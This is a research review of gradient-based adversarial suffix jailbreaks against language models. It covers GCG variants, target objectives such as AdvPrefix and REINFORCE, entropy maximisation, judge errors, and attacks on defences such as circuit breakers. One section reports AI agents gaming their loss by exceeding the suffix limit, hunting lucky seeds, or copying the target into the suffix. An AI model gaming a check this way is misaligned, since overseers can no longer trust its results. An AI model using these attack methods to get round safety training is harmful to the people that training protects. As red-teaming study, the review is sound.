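GCG normally adds its tokens after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, also optimised tokens placed before the request, using the same loss. They ran both versions on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. They then tried each set of tokens in both places and counted a success if either attempt worked.

| Model | Optimised and tested before | Optimised and tested after | Optimised before, tried in both places | Optimised after, tried in both places |
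|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

Neither position for the adversarial tokens is better in general. Placing them first made the attack much more successful on Qwen2.5 and much less successful on Mistral. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 requests. The older attack that Carlini and colleagues tested almost stopped working when its tokens came first, so GCG depends less on its tokens coming last.

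In the last two columns the attacker gets two attempts, so these rates can't be lower than the corresponding single-attempt rates. The second attempt usually added little on the model the tokens were optimised for, but it sometimes added a lot on another model. Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when they stayed at the end, and for 73% when success in either position counted. Testing only one position can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

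### Many short searches

GCG refines a single suffix for hundreds of steps, and an unlucky early choice can lead to a poor result. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divide the same 500 steps among several searches. They run ten searches of 30 steps with different random draws, choose four of the results, and continue each for another 50 steps. They take the final suffix from the fourteen that these runs produce.

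Xiao and colleagues also use a new rule for choosing suffixes. When GCG searches for a universal suffix, its total loss includes requests the model already answers, so it can lower the total by improving on these easy requests while hard ones still fail. The new rule first favours suffixes that reach a low loss on many requests, then ranks these by a weighted mix of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half.

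Suffixes were optimised for Llama 2 on 20 HarmBench requests and tested on 200 others, with three random seeds per experiment. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 43.7% to 78.7% for GCG and from 29.8% to 66.8% for I-GCG, which did worse than GCG even though it was meant to improve on it. All prompts also explicitly told the model to begin with the target phrase, which may explain why GCG's ASR was much higher here than the 19.5% that Liu and colleagues report for a universal suffix on Llama 2.

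Much of the gain comes from the selection rule. With many short searches, GCG reached 55.0% when the new rule was used only to choose the four suffixes, and 65.2% when it was used only for the final choice. The researchers did not report a version with many searches and the old rule throughout, so the effect of many searches alone is unclear from these results. However, when they kept the new rule and the total of 500 steps, starting with several searches generally produced suffixes that worked better on other models than starting with one, and ten was often the best number.

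Xiao and colleagues also report that the time for GCG fell from 471 to 195 minutes. They don't make clear why the same number of steps took less than half as long. The results with a second model, Yi 1.5 9B, are in the same direction, but they deserve less weight because, according to the caption, the standard deviations are placeholders.

### Algorithms written by AI agents

Methods given the same number of steps can differ a hundredfold in computation, and a time limit favours whichever method has faster software. *Claudini* (2026) instead gives every method the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic calculations. It estimates that a forward pass takes 2Nn FLOPs and a backward pass 4Nn, where N is the number of model parameters outside the embedding table and n is the number of tokens. The main limit was 10^17 FLOPs per attack. For a 7-billion-parameter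 model processing 25 tokens, that allows roughly 290,000 forward passes, or about 550 standard GCG steps.

The task was to make a model write ten random tokens using a 15-token suffix and no other user text. Random targets remove the help that a search gets from a natural phrase such as "Sure, here is", so the task measures only how well each method searches. The researchers implemented 33 earlier methods and removed most features designed for jailbreaking. They tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, which looks for good settings automatically, using 100 trials per method.

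The table gives the loss on new random targets, where lower is better. The average covers Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Average, default settings | Average, tuned | Llama 2, default settings | Llama 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 | 4.15 | 3.05 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.66 |
| Several swaps at once | 3.88 | 3.20 | 3.56 | 3.34 |
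| Rescaled gradients | 3.43 | 2.51 | 3.69 | 3.16 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | – | 4.12 | – |
| PGD (mixtures) | 4.44 | – | 3.54 | – |
| ADC (mixtures) | 4.47 | 6.03 | 6.63 | 10.89 |
| Best agent-written method | 1.85 | – | 4.49 | – |

The method with rescaled gradients adjusts the gradient as it passes back through the model's normalisation layers. It is also called I-GCG but is unrelated to the I-GCG method by Jia and colleagues, whose several-swap step has its own row.

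With default settings, momentum and several swaps lower GCG's average loss by about an eighth. Tuning GCG lowers it by about a quarter, to 3.26, which nearly matches the 3.23 of the best untuned method in the full comparison. A comparison of a carefully tuned new method with default GCG may therefore mostly measure the effect of tuning. Faster-GCG did much worse than plain GCG, with an average loss between 10.5 and 11.0. Its settings or the reimplementation could explain this, and a poor result on random tokens does not prove that a method is poor at jailbreaking.

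In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to beat these methods. It read their code and results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it, examined the loss and tried again. It did this 100 times, first on Qwen2.5, then on Llama 2 and finally on Gemma. Its sixth version beat the best Optuna-tuned method on Qwen2.5, and version 82 reached a loss about a tenth of that method's.

Most of this progress came from recombining parts of existing methods. Version 6 combined the gradient rescaling in the table with ADC, which optimises mixtures of tokens and gradually sharpens them. Version 26 also changed how ADC sums the losses of parallel searches, and version 82 was one of 46 variants of version 26 with different settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as changing some tokens at random. When the agent started with only GCG and internet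 access, its best loss on Qwen2.5 was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, independently found the same basic idea and reached a similar loss. GLM-5.1 failed to beat the best tuned baseline.

The researchers also tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The goal was to make it answer 50 ordinary requests with the single word "Hacked". Version 82 succeeded every time, while the best Optuna-tuned method succeeded 82% of the time. No agent had worked on this model or this task, so the improvement was not specific to random tokens. Agent-written methods also outperformed the earlier ones against an open-weight safety classifier.

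The advantage did not extend to Llama 2, where version 82 had a loss of 4.49, slightly worse than untuned GCG (4.15) and clearly worse than tuned GCG (3.05). The agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on Llama 2, so too few experiments on that model can't explain the result.

### Low loss on the wrong examples

A suffix can lower the loss on one prompt by exploiting quirks of its wording. For example, a token might combine with the prompt's last word in a way that favours the target, a benefit that disappears on a new prompt. The search cannot distinguish this token from one that would help with any prompt, because both lower the loss. Training on many prompts reduces the problem, because a token then has to help with most of them to lower the total loss.

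The settings of a search can overfit their training examples in the same way. When Optuna tuned ADC on Qwen2.5, ADC's loss on new targets fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on that model, but the same settings raised its loss on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. Developing a method on several models can help, but a method developed on one model can also work well on others. The agent wrote version 15 while working only on Qwen2.5, and that version averaged a loss of 1.88 over all five models, almost as good as version 82.

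Agents can also lower the training loss without improving the algorithm. Late in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the allowed limit, look for lucky random seeds and start each search from the previous best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but these tricks did not help on held-out examples. Within eight attempts on the random-token task, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target into the starting suffix, because the suffix was longer than the target. The researchers excluded that version from their main comparison.

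## Why is a fixed opening phrase a poor target, and what can replace it?

A model can write "Sure, here is" and still not give a harmful answer, so a search that reaches a lower loss does not always produce a better attack. The phrase became the usual target because of how models respond to prefilling, in which an experimenter writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) notes that prefilling an agreement often leads to compliance. Xiao and colleagues still used an affirmative opening in 2026 for their many short searches.

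### Agreement without an answer

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks with the usual target on 50 harmful requests and four models, then labelled the answers by hand. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers (which stop after the opening or turn into a refusal) and unfaithful answers (which change the subject or are not realistic). In one unfaithful answer, the model agreed to explain how to plant a bomb on a plane but then gave gardening advice.

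About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and usually gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Across the models, suffixes with a lower loss led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful answers, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

Zhu and colleagues then prefilled the model's response with the target phrase, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the failure rate remained high. No search can do better than a loss of zero, so the failures must be due largely to the target.

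*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes a shortcut by which a search can reach a low loss. Some of the optimised prompts contained part of the target text, which encouraged the model to repeat it. Llama 2 was particularly likely to go back to refusing after opening its response this way.

The same thing happens with harmless targets. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes suffixes that make a model answer from a supplied passage, even if the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. One target was the planted answer followed by "because". In the failures, the model gave the planted answer and then argued against it, and examples with lower loss failed more often. When the target instead ended with a full stop and the model's end-of-turn token, the response ended before the model could retract the answer. This works for answers of a few words, but an attacker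 who wants a page of instructions can't end the response so early.

Choosing suffixes by loss can also discard ones that work. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) attacked a model that generates text by diffusion. When the adversarial tokens were placed before the request, the share of attacks that found a working prompt at some step was 11 percentage points higher than the share that returned one at the end. The loss fluctuated a lot on this model, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary language models.

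*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even successful attacks tend to make the model repeat the target phrase word for word, while an entropy-based objective typically produces more natural answers.

### An improbable phrase that developers can train against

Some models are very unlikely to begin a response with "Sure". Thompson and Sklar gave Llama 3 8B a request for bomb-making instructions and measured a first-token probability of 4 × 10^−6 for "Here" and 8 × 10^−15 for "Sure". The first-token loss therefore starts at about 12 for "Here" and 32 for "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues changed the target from "Sure, here is" to "Here is" for this model, GCG reached lower losses, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed the same or rose only slightly.

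Averaging the loss over the target can hide a failure at the first token. Suppose a ten-token target has a loss of 3.0 on its first token and 0.02 on each of the others. The average is only 0.32, but the model has a 5% chance of producing the first token. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps of a GCG run. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either at the last step or over the whole run. They suspected that the average loss was hiding failures at the first token.

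A fixed target also gives developers something specific to train against. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some developers have trained models to avoid the usual phrase or to correct themselves after writing it, though their only evidence is the pattern of failures. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that reshapes the loss GCG minimises and keeps it higher throughout the search than it is on the undefended model. Even if the loss on one phrase is high, the model might still comply after a different opening.

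### Making refusals less likely

The first repairs date from 2024. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that refusals are more alike than harmful answers, and so are easier to describe in a loss function. They listed refusal phrases such as "sorry, i cannot" and added a penalty for every place in the answer where one could appear. If q is the probability of a token in such a phrase, the penalty is

−log(1 − q)

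The loss −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of a refusal, is 2.3 when q is 90% and 0.01 when q is 1%. Reversing the sign of the usual loss would instead give log q, which falls without limit as q approaches zero. The search could then keep improving its score by making already unlikely refusals even less likely.

The full objective adds this penalty, times a chosen weight, to the loss for an affirmative opening. Zhou and colleagues also wanted early tokens in the opening to count for more, with weights that fall from 1 to 0.5 along the target. Their printed formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight. After taking the logarithm, the weights only add a constant, which doesn't affect how suffixes rank, so their software presumably weights the losses instead.

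Against Llama 2, the new objective had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than GCG's, both on average and in the best run. Against Vicuna and Mistral, both objectives reached nearly 100%, so those results don't show which is better. With the new objective, the suffix with the lowest loss at the last step of the search was also the most successful.

The weakness of this objective is that it relies on a list of refusal phrases, so a model that declines in other words, changes the subject or repeats the request incurs little or no penalty.

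### Imitating a compliant copy

Thompson and Sklar let a modified copy of the model supply the target. They fine-tuned the copy on 2,500 examples of harmful answers, which removed its safety training, and had it write the beginning of an answer to the request. They then searched for a prompt that would make the original model's next-token probabilities match the copy's at each position in that text. In its usual form, the loss for one position is

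−Σ_v p_copy(v) log p_model(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. A second version of the method matches activations instead of probabilities.

The copy behaves much like the original model, so its answers are likely to be ones the original could also give. Matching the copy's probabilities also depends less on exact wording. If the copy gives "steps" a probability of 50% and "instructions" 40%, the loss is lowest when the original gives them the same probabilities. A target-string loss would reward only the word the copy happened to write.

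The first few tokens still have a fixed target. Thompson and Sklar give no further credit once a token's probability passes 60%, so that the search doesn't keep working on tokens that are already likely.

The reported attack success rates on AdvBench are above 93% for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. These figures don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the method also used longer attacks, allowed the search to insert and delete tokens, and favoured readable text. The attacker also has to remove the safety training from a copy of the model before starting the search, so the method is useful mainly for testing the original model or attacking other models.

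### Choosing a better opening

AdvPrefix keeps the target-string loss but chooses a new opening, or prefix, for each model and request. Zhu and colleagues published the method at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It has two criteria:

- **Success when prefilled.** If the experimenter supplies the prefix, the model should often continue with a complete and faithful answer.
- **Low negative log-likelihood.** The prefix should already be fairly probable before the search begins, so that a suffix can make the model write it.

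The first criterion addresses empty agreement, and the second addresses improbable phrases. They often conflict, because a longer prefix commits the model more firmly but is less probable. Zhu and colleagues combine them in a score, which can be written as

score = 20 × log(prefilled success rate) − negative log-likelihood

With natural logarithms, doubling the success rate adds 20 × 0.69, or about 14 points, to the score. A prefix that works twice as often can therefore score higher even if it is up to a million times less probable.

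The software makes candidate prefixes by cutting answers from models without safety training at various lengths. The target model steers the wording of these answers towards its own style. The software then has the target model complete each candidate 25 times and scores the results with a judge model. Because the final suffix doesn't exist yet, a handwritten prompt takes its place. Success with this prompt correlated with success in the eventual attack.

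The next table gives results for GCG with 20-token suffixes, scored by the same judge.

| Model | Target | Successful | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Default | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | AdvPrefix | 24.0% | 70.0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Default | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | AdvPrefix | 54.6% | 23.7% | 4.1% | 17.5% |
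| Llama 3.1 8B | Default | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvPrefix | 45.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Default | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvPrefix | 42.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 35.0% |

With the new prefixes, unfaithful answers became more common on Llama 3.1 as refusals became rarer, and direct refusals on Gemma 2 rose from 4% to 17%.

A stronger search helps more when the target is better. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens barely helped the default target on the three newer models, but it raised AdvPrefix's ASR by 9 to 15 percentage points. On Llama 3, AdvPrefix's ASR was then 69.7%, compared with 16.4% for the default.

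The paper's headline gain for Llama 3, from 14% to 80%, comes from a different setting, in which GCG optimised the whole 40-token prompt without the original request. The gains there were also large when measured with three other judges, so the result does not depend on the judge that helped choose the prefixes.

AdvPrefix can also accept any of several prefixes by minimising the negative logarithm of their combined probability. With 20-token suffixes, using four prefixes instead of one raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 from 45% to 60%, but made little difference on the other models.

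### Scoring the model's own answers

A prefix, however well chosen, is still only a stand-in for a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes an objective that rewards the answer itself. If P(y | s) is the probability of answer y given suffix s, and R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1, the search maximises the expected score:

J(s) = Σ_y P(y | s) R(y)

If the judge's score is an accurate probability that the answer is harmful, J is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer.

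Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but a few samples are enough for an estimate. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

∇J = Σ_y P(y | s) R(y) ∇log P(y | s)

This is an average over the model's own answers, so an attack can estimate its gradient by sampling some answers, scoring each one, and using the scores to weight the gradients of their log-probabilities. This method does not need a gradient from the judge. It is called REINFORCE and comes from reinforcement learning.

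To make the estimate less noisy, the method subtracts the average score of the other samples from each sample's score. Suppose the aim is pirate talk, and a judge scores four answers 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first answer gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each of the others gets 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27. The search then looks for swaps that make the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. A small added constant keeps the weights from all being zero when every answer scores zero.

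The objective depends on meaning because the judge scores the whole sampled text, and any wording can earn a high score. It adapts to the model because the targets are mostly answers the model has just produced. Ordinary GCG is the special case with one fixed answer and a score of 1.

At the start of a search, almost every sampled answer is a refusal, which gives the search little to work with. The method therefore uses up to four answers:

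- the usual affirmative phrase, extended by the model
- a random sample
- the model's most likely answer
- a harmful answer from earlier in the search, once there is one

In one run on Llama 3 8B, a randomly sampled answer was harmful at step 7, and the most likely answer became harmful at step 17. After that, the affirmative phrase became less likely again, because the search had found another way to get a harmful answer.

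With GCG as the search method, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 35% to 73% for Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% for Llama 2 7B, from 63% to 87% for Gemma 1.1 7B and from 86% to 95% for Vicuna. With projected gradient descent (PGD), it rose only from 17% to 22% for Llama 2.

The researchers also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt the internal representations behind harmful answers. They tried AdvPrefix both as an ordinary GCG target and as the starting phrase for REINFORCE.

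| Model | GCG, default phrase | GCG, AdvPrefix | REINFORCE, default phrase | REINFORCE, AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 70% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 14% | 23% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better prefix worked nearly as well as REINFORCE. Against circuit breakers, REINFORCE helped much more, and a good starting phrase still doubled its success. The paper's headline rise from 2% to 50% is less informative because the 50% covers only requests on which GCG had already broken the undefended model, and those searches started from harmful answers that model had given.

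REINFORCE makes each GCG step slower. On Llama 3, a step took 1.3 seconds with the default target and between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds with REINFORCE. Steps took longest when the answers were long and harmful, mainly because GCG then had to compute the probability of 128-token answers for every candidate suffix. Across one set of experiments, the average step took 9.4 times as long. Even so, REINFORCE outperformed standard GCG on Llama 3 for most time budgets, including when standard GCG ran for 5,000 steps.

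Most of the benefit of REINFORCE seems to come from using it to select candidates rather than to propose them. GCG did better than usual even with random token swaps, as long as it used REINFORCE to select among them, and the gradient for the default phrase was good enough for proposing candidates.

### What each objective rewards

All five objectives in the table need white-box access when used with GCG.

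| Objective | What earns a better score | What the attacker needs besides the model | How a suffix can score well without a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | A high probability of "Sure, here is ..." | A phrase for each request | The model agrees, then refuses, stops or wanders |
| Don't Say No | The phrase, plus a low probability of listed refusals | A list of refusal phrases | The model declines in other words or changes the subject |
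| FLRT | Probabilities or activations close to those of a compliant copy | Harmful training examples and a fine-tuned copy | The match holds on the copy's text, but the model's own answer goes elsewhere |
| AdvPrefix | A high probability of a prefix chosen for this model | Models without safety training, and a judge | The model writes the prefix but does not continue as it did in the prefilling tests |
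| REINFORCE | High judge scores on sampled answers | A judge that runs throughout the search | The answer exploits the judge's mistakes |

### When the judge is wrong

Automatic judges make the most mistakes on the kinds of answer these attacks often produce. On 800 answers that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand, common judges never mistook a direct refusal for a success, but they often accepted incomplete and unfaithful answers. These errors raised the measured attack success rate for Gemma 2 to nearly 40%, when the true rate was 10%. HarmBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 86.6% of all answers and on 76% of those from Gemma 2. Combining judges doesn't solve the problem. On 300 answers labelled by Zhou and colleagues, a vote among three automatic methods was right 82% of the time.

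An objective that includes a judge can make these errors more frequent, because the search favours whatever the judge scores highly. The PGD experiments can test this because they used one HarmBench judge for the reward and another to score the results. With the default phrase, the two judges' ASRs for Gemma 1.1 2B differed by 8 percentage points on 128-token answers. With REINFORCE, the ASR was 96% under the reward judge and 70% under the other, a gap of 26 points. On all five models, REINFORCE raised the reward judge's ASR relative to the other judge's. On Llama 3, the ASR under the second judge was lower with REINFORCE than with the default phrase, at 48% against 55%.

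The result is less damaging for complete answers. At 512 tokens, the second judge scored REINFORCE higher on every model, so exploiting the first judge can't explain the whole gain. The GCG experiments have no such check, because the same judge supplied the reward and the final score. The researchers saw no systematic problem in a random selection of successful attacks, but in one of them, the response to a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught begins by advising the user to find legal content.

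The REINFORCE method blocks one shortcut by giving the judge the original request without the suffix, so the suffix can influence the judge only through the model's answer. AdvPrefix is less exposed to the judge's errors because it uses the judge before the search starts, although picking the highest-scoring prefixes still favours those that the judge overrates.

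## What does an attack gain by maximising entropy?

An entropy objective rewards a suffix for making the model less certain how to begin its response. Unlike target phrases, refusal lists, compliant copies and judge scores, it does not describe an answer that the attacker wants or wants to avoid. On most models in the main experiment, it produced at least one harmful answer in fifty samples about as often as the usual target phrase did, and sometimes after fewer steps. An attacker who samples only one answer gains little from it, and after a long search does worse than with the target phrase.

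Beyer, Scholten and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed the method. They described an early version of the work in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and presented the revised paper, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### The objective

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If p(v) is the probability of token v,

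H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose a model has only four possible first tokens. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If they are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.33 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39.

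The search looks for a suffix s that minimises

L(s) = −H(p(y_1 | x, s, c, y_1 ∈ A))

where y_1 is the first token of the answer, x and c are the text before and after the suffix, and A is a set of allowed tokens. The software ignores tokens outside A and rescales the other probabilities to add up to one. A leaves out control tokens such as the one that ends the text, so a suffix earns no credit for making the model consider stopping at once.

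GCG proposes and tests swaps as before, but it needs no target text. The loss depends on the probabilities of a single token, so an attacker without the weights could compute it if a service revealed those probabilities, but would need a search method that works without gradients.

The Munich method raises the entropy of the model's output, but searches over mixtures of tokens sometimes use entropy for an unrelated purpose. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a schedule that steadily lowers the entropy of the mixtures in the suffix, while the objective remains a target-string loss.

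### Why a small chance can be enough

If each answer has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that at least one of fifty answers succeeds is 39% when p = 1% and more than 99% when p = 10%. An attacker who can sample fifty answers and recognise a good one therefore has little use for a suffix that works every time.

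This calculation is too optimistic when prompts differ. If half the prompts have a 2% chance of success per answer and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but ASR@50 is only 32%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore fits a distribution of success chances across prompts before predicting the result of many samples. Repeated attempts also help only if the answers can differ, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) stresses; greedy decoding would normally return the same answer fifty times.

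Someone who needs a dependable attack would use a stricter measure. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as broken only if every attempt succeeds. By that standard, a suffix with a 10% chance of success on each attempt is almost useless.

### Dividing computation between search and sampling

Beyer and colleagues treat sampling as part of the attack and ask how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and generating answers. Ordinary GCG uses almost all of its computation on the prompt and less than 0.01% on the single answer it generates at the end. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 90 answers of 256 tokens each.

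Drawing all the samples at the end of the search, spreading them evenly over it, and spreading them over a block of steps near the end performed similarly, and all three did much better than a single greedy answer. Matching the harm that the original attacks achieved was usually most efficient with between 100 and 200 samples. Adding samples to existing attacks raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 37 percentage points at equal computation, or reached the same result with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

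The number of answers sampled per prompt can also change which model looks safer. With the usual GCG objective and one answer per prompt, the ASR was 25% for Gemma 3 1B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With fifty answers, it was 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

An attacker who needs only one success in fifty answers may do better by making the answers more varied than by pushing the model towards one particular opening, which is the reason for maximising entropy.

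### Entropy against the usual phrase

The main experiment used the first 100 HarmBench prompts and four open models. Two were ordinary chat models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The others were Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, which had been trained to return to refusing even after it had begun to comply.

GCG used its usual batch size and shortlists. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely. StrongREJECT, a judge model, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when GCG optimises for the usual affirmative phrase and when it maximises entropy.

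| Model | Steps | Phrase, 1 answer | Entropy, 1 answer | Phrase, 50 answers | Entropy, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 250 | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22% | 23% | 46% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 250 | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 5 | 1% | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 250 | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
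| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 5 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 250 | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With fifty answers per prompt, the entropy objective is clearly ahead on Llama 3.1 after five steps, and probably ahead on Gemma. By step 250, the phrase objective has caught up on Llama 3.1 and overtaken entropy on Gemma. With one answer per prompt, the two objectives are about level after five steps, and entropy is behind on every model after 250.

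The Gemma results fit the purpose of the entropy objective particularly well. Between steps 5 and 250, its success rate with one answer fell from 11% to 6%, while its rate with fifty answers rose from 56% to 79%. The later suffixes seem to have given more prompts a modest chance of success.

Many of the gaps between the two objectives are too small to interpret. With 100 prompts, a rate near 80% has a standard error of about four points, so 84% against 79% on Llama 3.1 is close to a tie. Elsewhere, the same paper reports a lower ASR@50 for GCG with the affirmative phrase, 65% instead of 79% on Llama 3.1 and 37% instead of 52% on the deeply aligned Llama 2. Different settings may explain these drops, but they are larger than the gaps between the objectives. *AdversariaLLM* showed that corrections to attack software can have an even larger effect.

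The single-answer rates are especially rough. An ASR@50 of 55% on Llama 2 requires an average success rate of at least 1.6% per answer, and more if some prompts are easier than others. The 1% in the table must therefore be a slight underestimate, probably because it was measured on few answers.

Beyer and colleagues suggest starting a search by maximising entropy and switching later to the affirmative phrase as the target. The table makes this plausible, at least for ordinary chat models, but they leave the idea for future work.

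### Could the attacker just raise the temperature?

Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to vary a model's answers. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. In the four-token example, a temperature of 2 lowers the most likely token from 97% to 77% and raises each of the others from 1% to 8%. The higher temperature also flattens the distribution at every later position, so unlikely tokens accumulate and the text soon becomes incoherent. The entropy suffix is optimised only for uncertainty at the first token, and the model can write normally after that.

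Without a suffix, fifty samples from Llama 3.1 gave an attack success rate of 46%, compared with 84% for the entropy suffix after 250 steps. A thousand samples raised the rate without a suffix to 65%. The success rate peaked at a temperature of about 1 and fell sharply above it. In another set of results in the paper, the rate for a thousand samples was 61% at a temperature of 0.7 and 71% at a temperature of 1, both well below the suffix's 84%.

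However, this comparison holds the number of answers equal, but not the computation. One step of GCG takes about as much computation as generating 90 answers, so 250 steps take as much as roughly 23,000 answers. Five steps of entropy search plus fifty answers take about as much as 500 answers, and gave an ASR of 64%. Without a suffix, the ASR was between 44% and 56% for 100 answers and between 61% and 71% for 1,000, depending on the temperature. On Llama 3.1, then, a short entropy search may be no better than plain sampling with the same computation. Five steps with the affirmative phrase gave 46%, the same as fifty samples without a suffix.

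The case for a suffix is stronger on the deeply aligned Llama 2. A thousand answers without a suffix gave an ASR of 9%, while fifty answers with an entropy suffix gave 55%.

### Answers that open more naturally

On one request for violent fiction, the phrase-optimised attack made Gemma open with "Sure, here's a graphic description", while the entropy attack made it open with a description of rain falling on an iron roof. When asked for a similar but harmless description, Gemma opened with the sun over a valley, so the entropy attack's opening was closer to how Gemma normally writes.

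The researchers checked this by comparing the first words of harmful answers with the first words of the unattacked model's answers to benign requests. They used the KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

which is zero when the two distributions P and Q over words w are the same and grows as they differ. (Their version is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which distribution comes first.) The divergence was lower for entropy than for the phrase. The result is almost guaranteed if successful phrase attacks make the model begin with "Sure" and the model rarely does so otherwise. It also covers only the first word, so it says little about the style of the rest of the answer.

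An attack that maximises entropy has no target phrase, so it also avoids errors in the target. For one HarmBench request about a romance scam, the target phrase mentions a technical support scam instead. The suffix optimised for that phrase made Llama 3.1 write about the wrong scam, while with the entropy suffix the model followed the request.

### Fewer refusals, but not more harmful compliance

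A suffix can raise the rate of harmful answers in two ways, because

P(harmful) = P(not refused) × P(harmful | not refused)

An attack can make refusals rarer, or it can make the remaining answers more harmful. GCG mostly makes refusals rarer. Beyer and colleagues sampled many answers at each step of GCG's runs and found that the judge's scores fell into clusters. Refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. As the search went on, answers moved out of the refusal cluster, but the harmful share of the remaining answers hardly changed, except with the deeply aligned Llama 2.

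Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are not refusals without the suffix, and that 40% of those are harmful, so 8% of all answers are harmful. If the suffix raises the share of non-refusals to 60% and 40% of them are still harmful, the overall rate rises to 24%, even though an answer that isn't a refusal is no more likely to be harmful than before.

The REINFORCE version of GCG, which rewards judged harm instead of an affirmative phrase, produced much the same pattern, even when StrongREJECT supplied the reward, so the affirmative phrase does not seem to be the cause. The researchers have no explanation for the pattern.

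The entropy objective moved answers out of the refusal cluster sooner than the affirmative phrase did, with a visible difference by step 10 on Llama 3.1. By the end, though, it left more answers with scores between 0.2 and 0.4, while the affirmative phrase produced more high scores. Maximising entropy doesn't direct the search towards any particular kind of answer, so some of the probability it removes from refusals goes to answers that are useless to the attacker.

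### Why does harm appear without a harmful goal?

The attacker's request already contains the goal. The most obvious response to a request for a phishing email is to write one, but safety training replaces that response with a refusal. If the suffix can make that refusal less certain, it doesn't need to describe the email.

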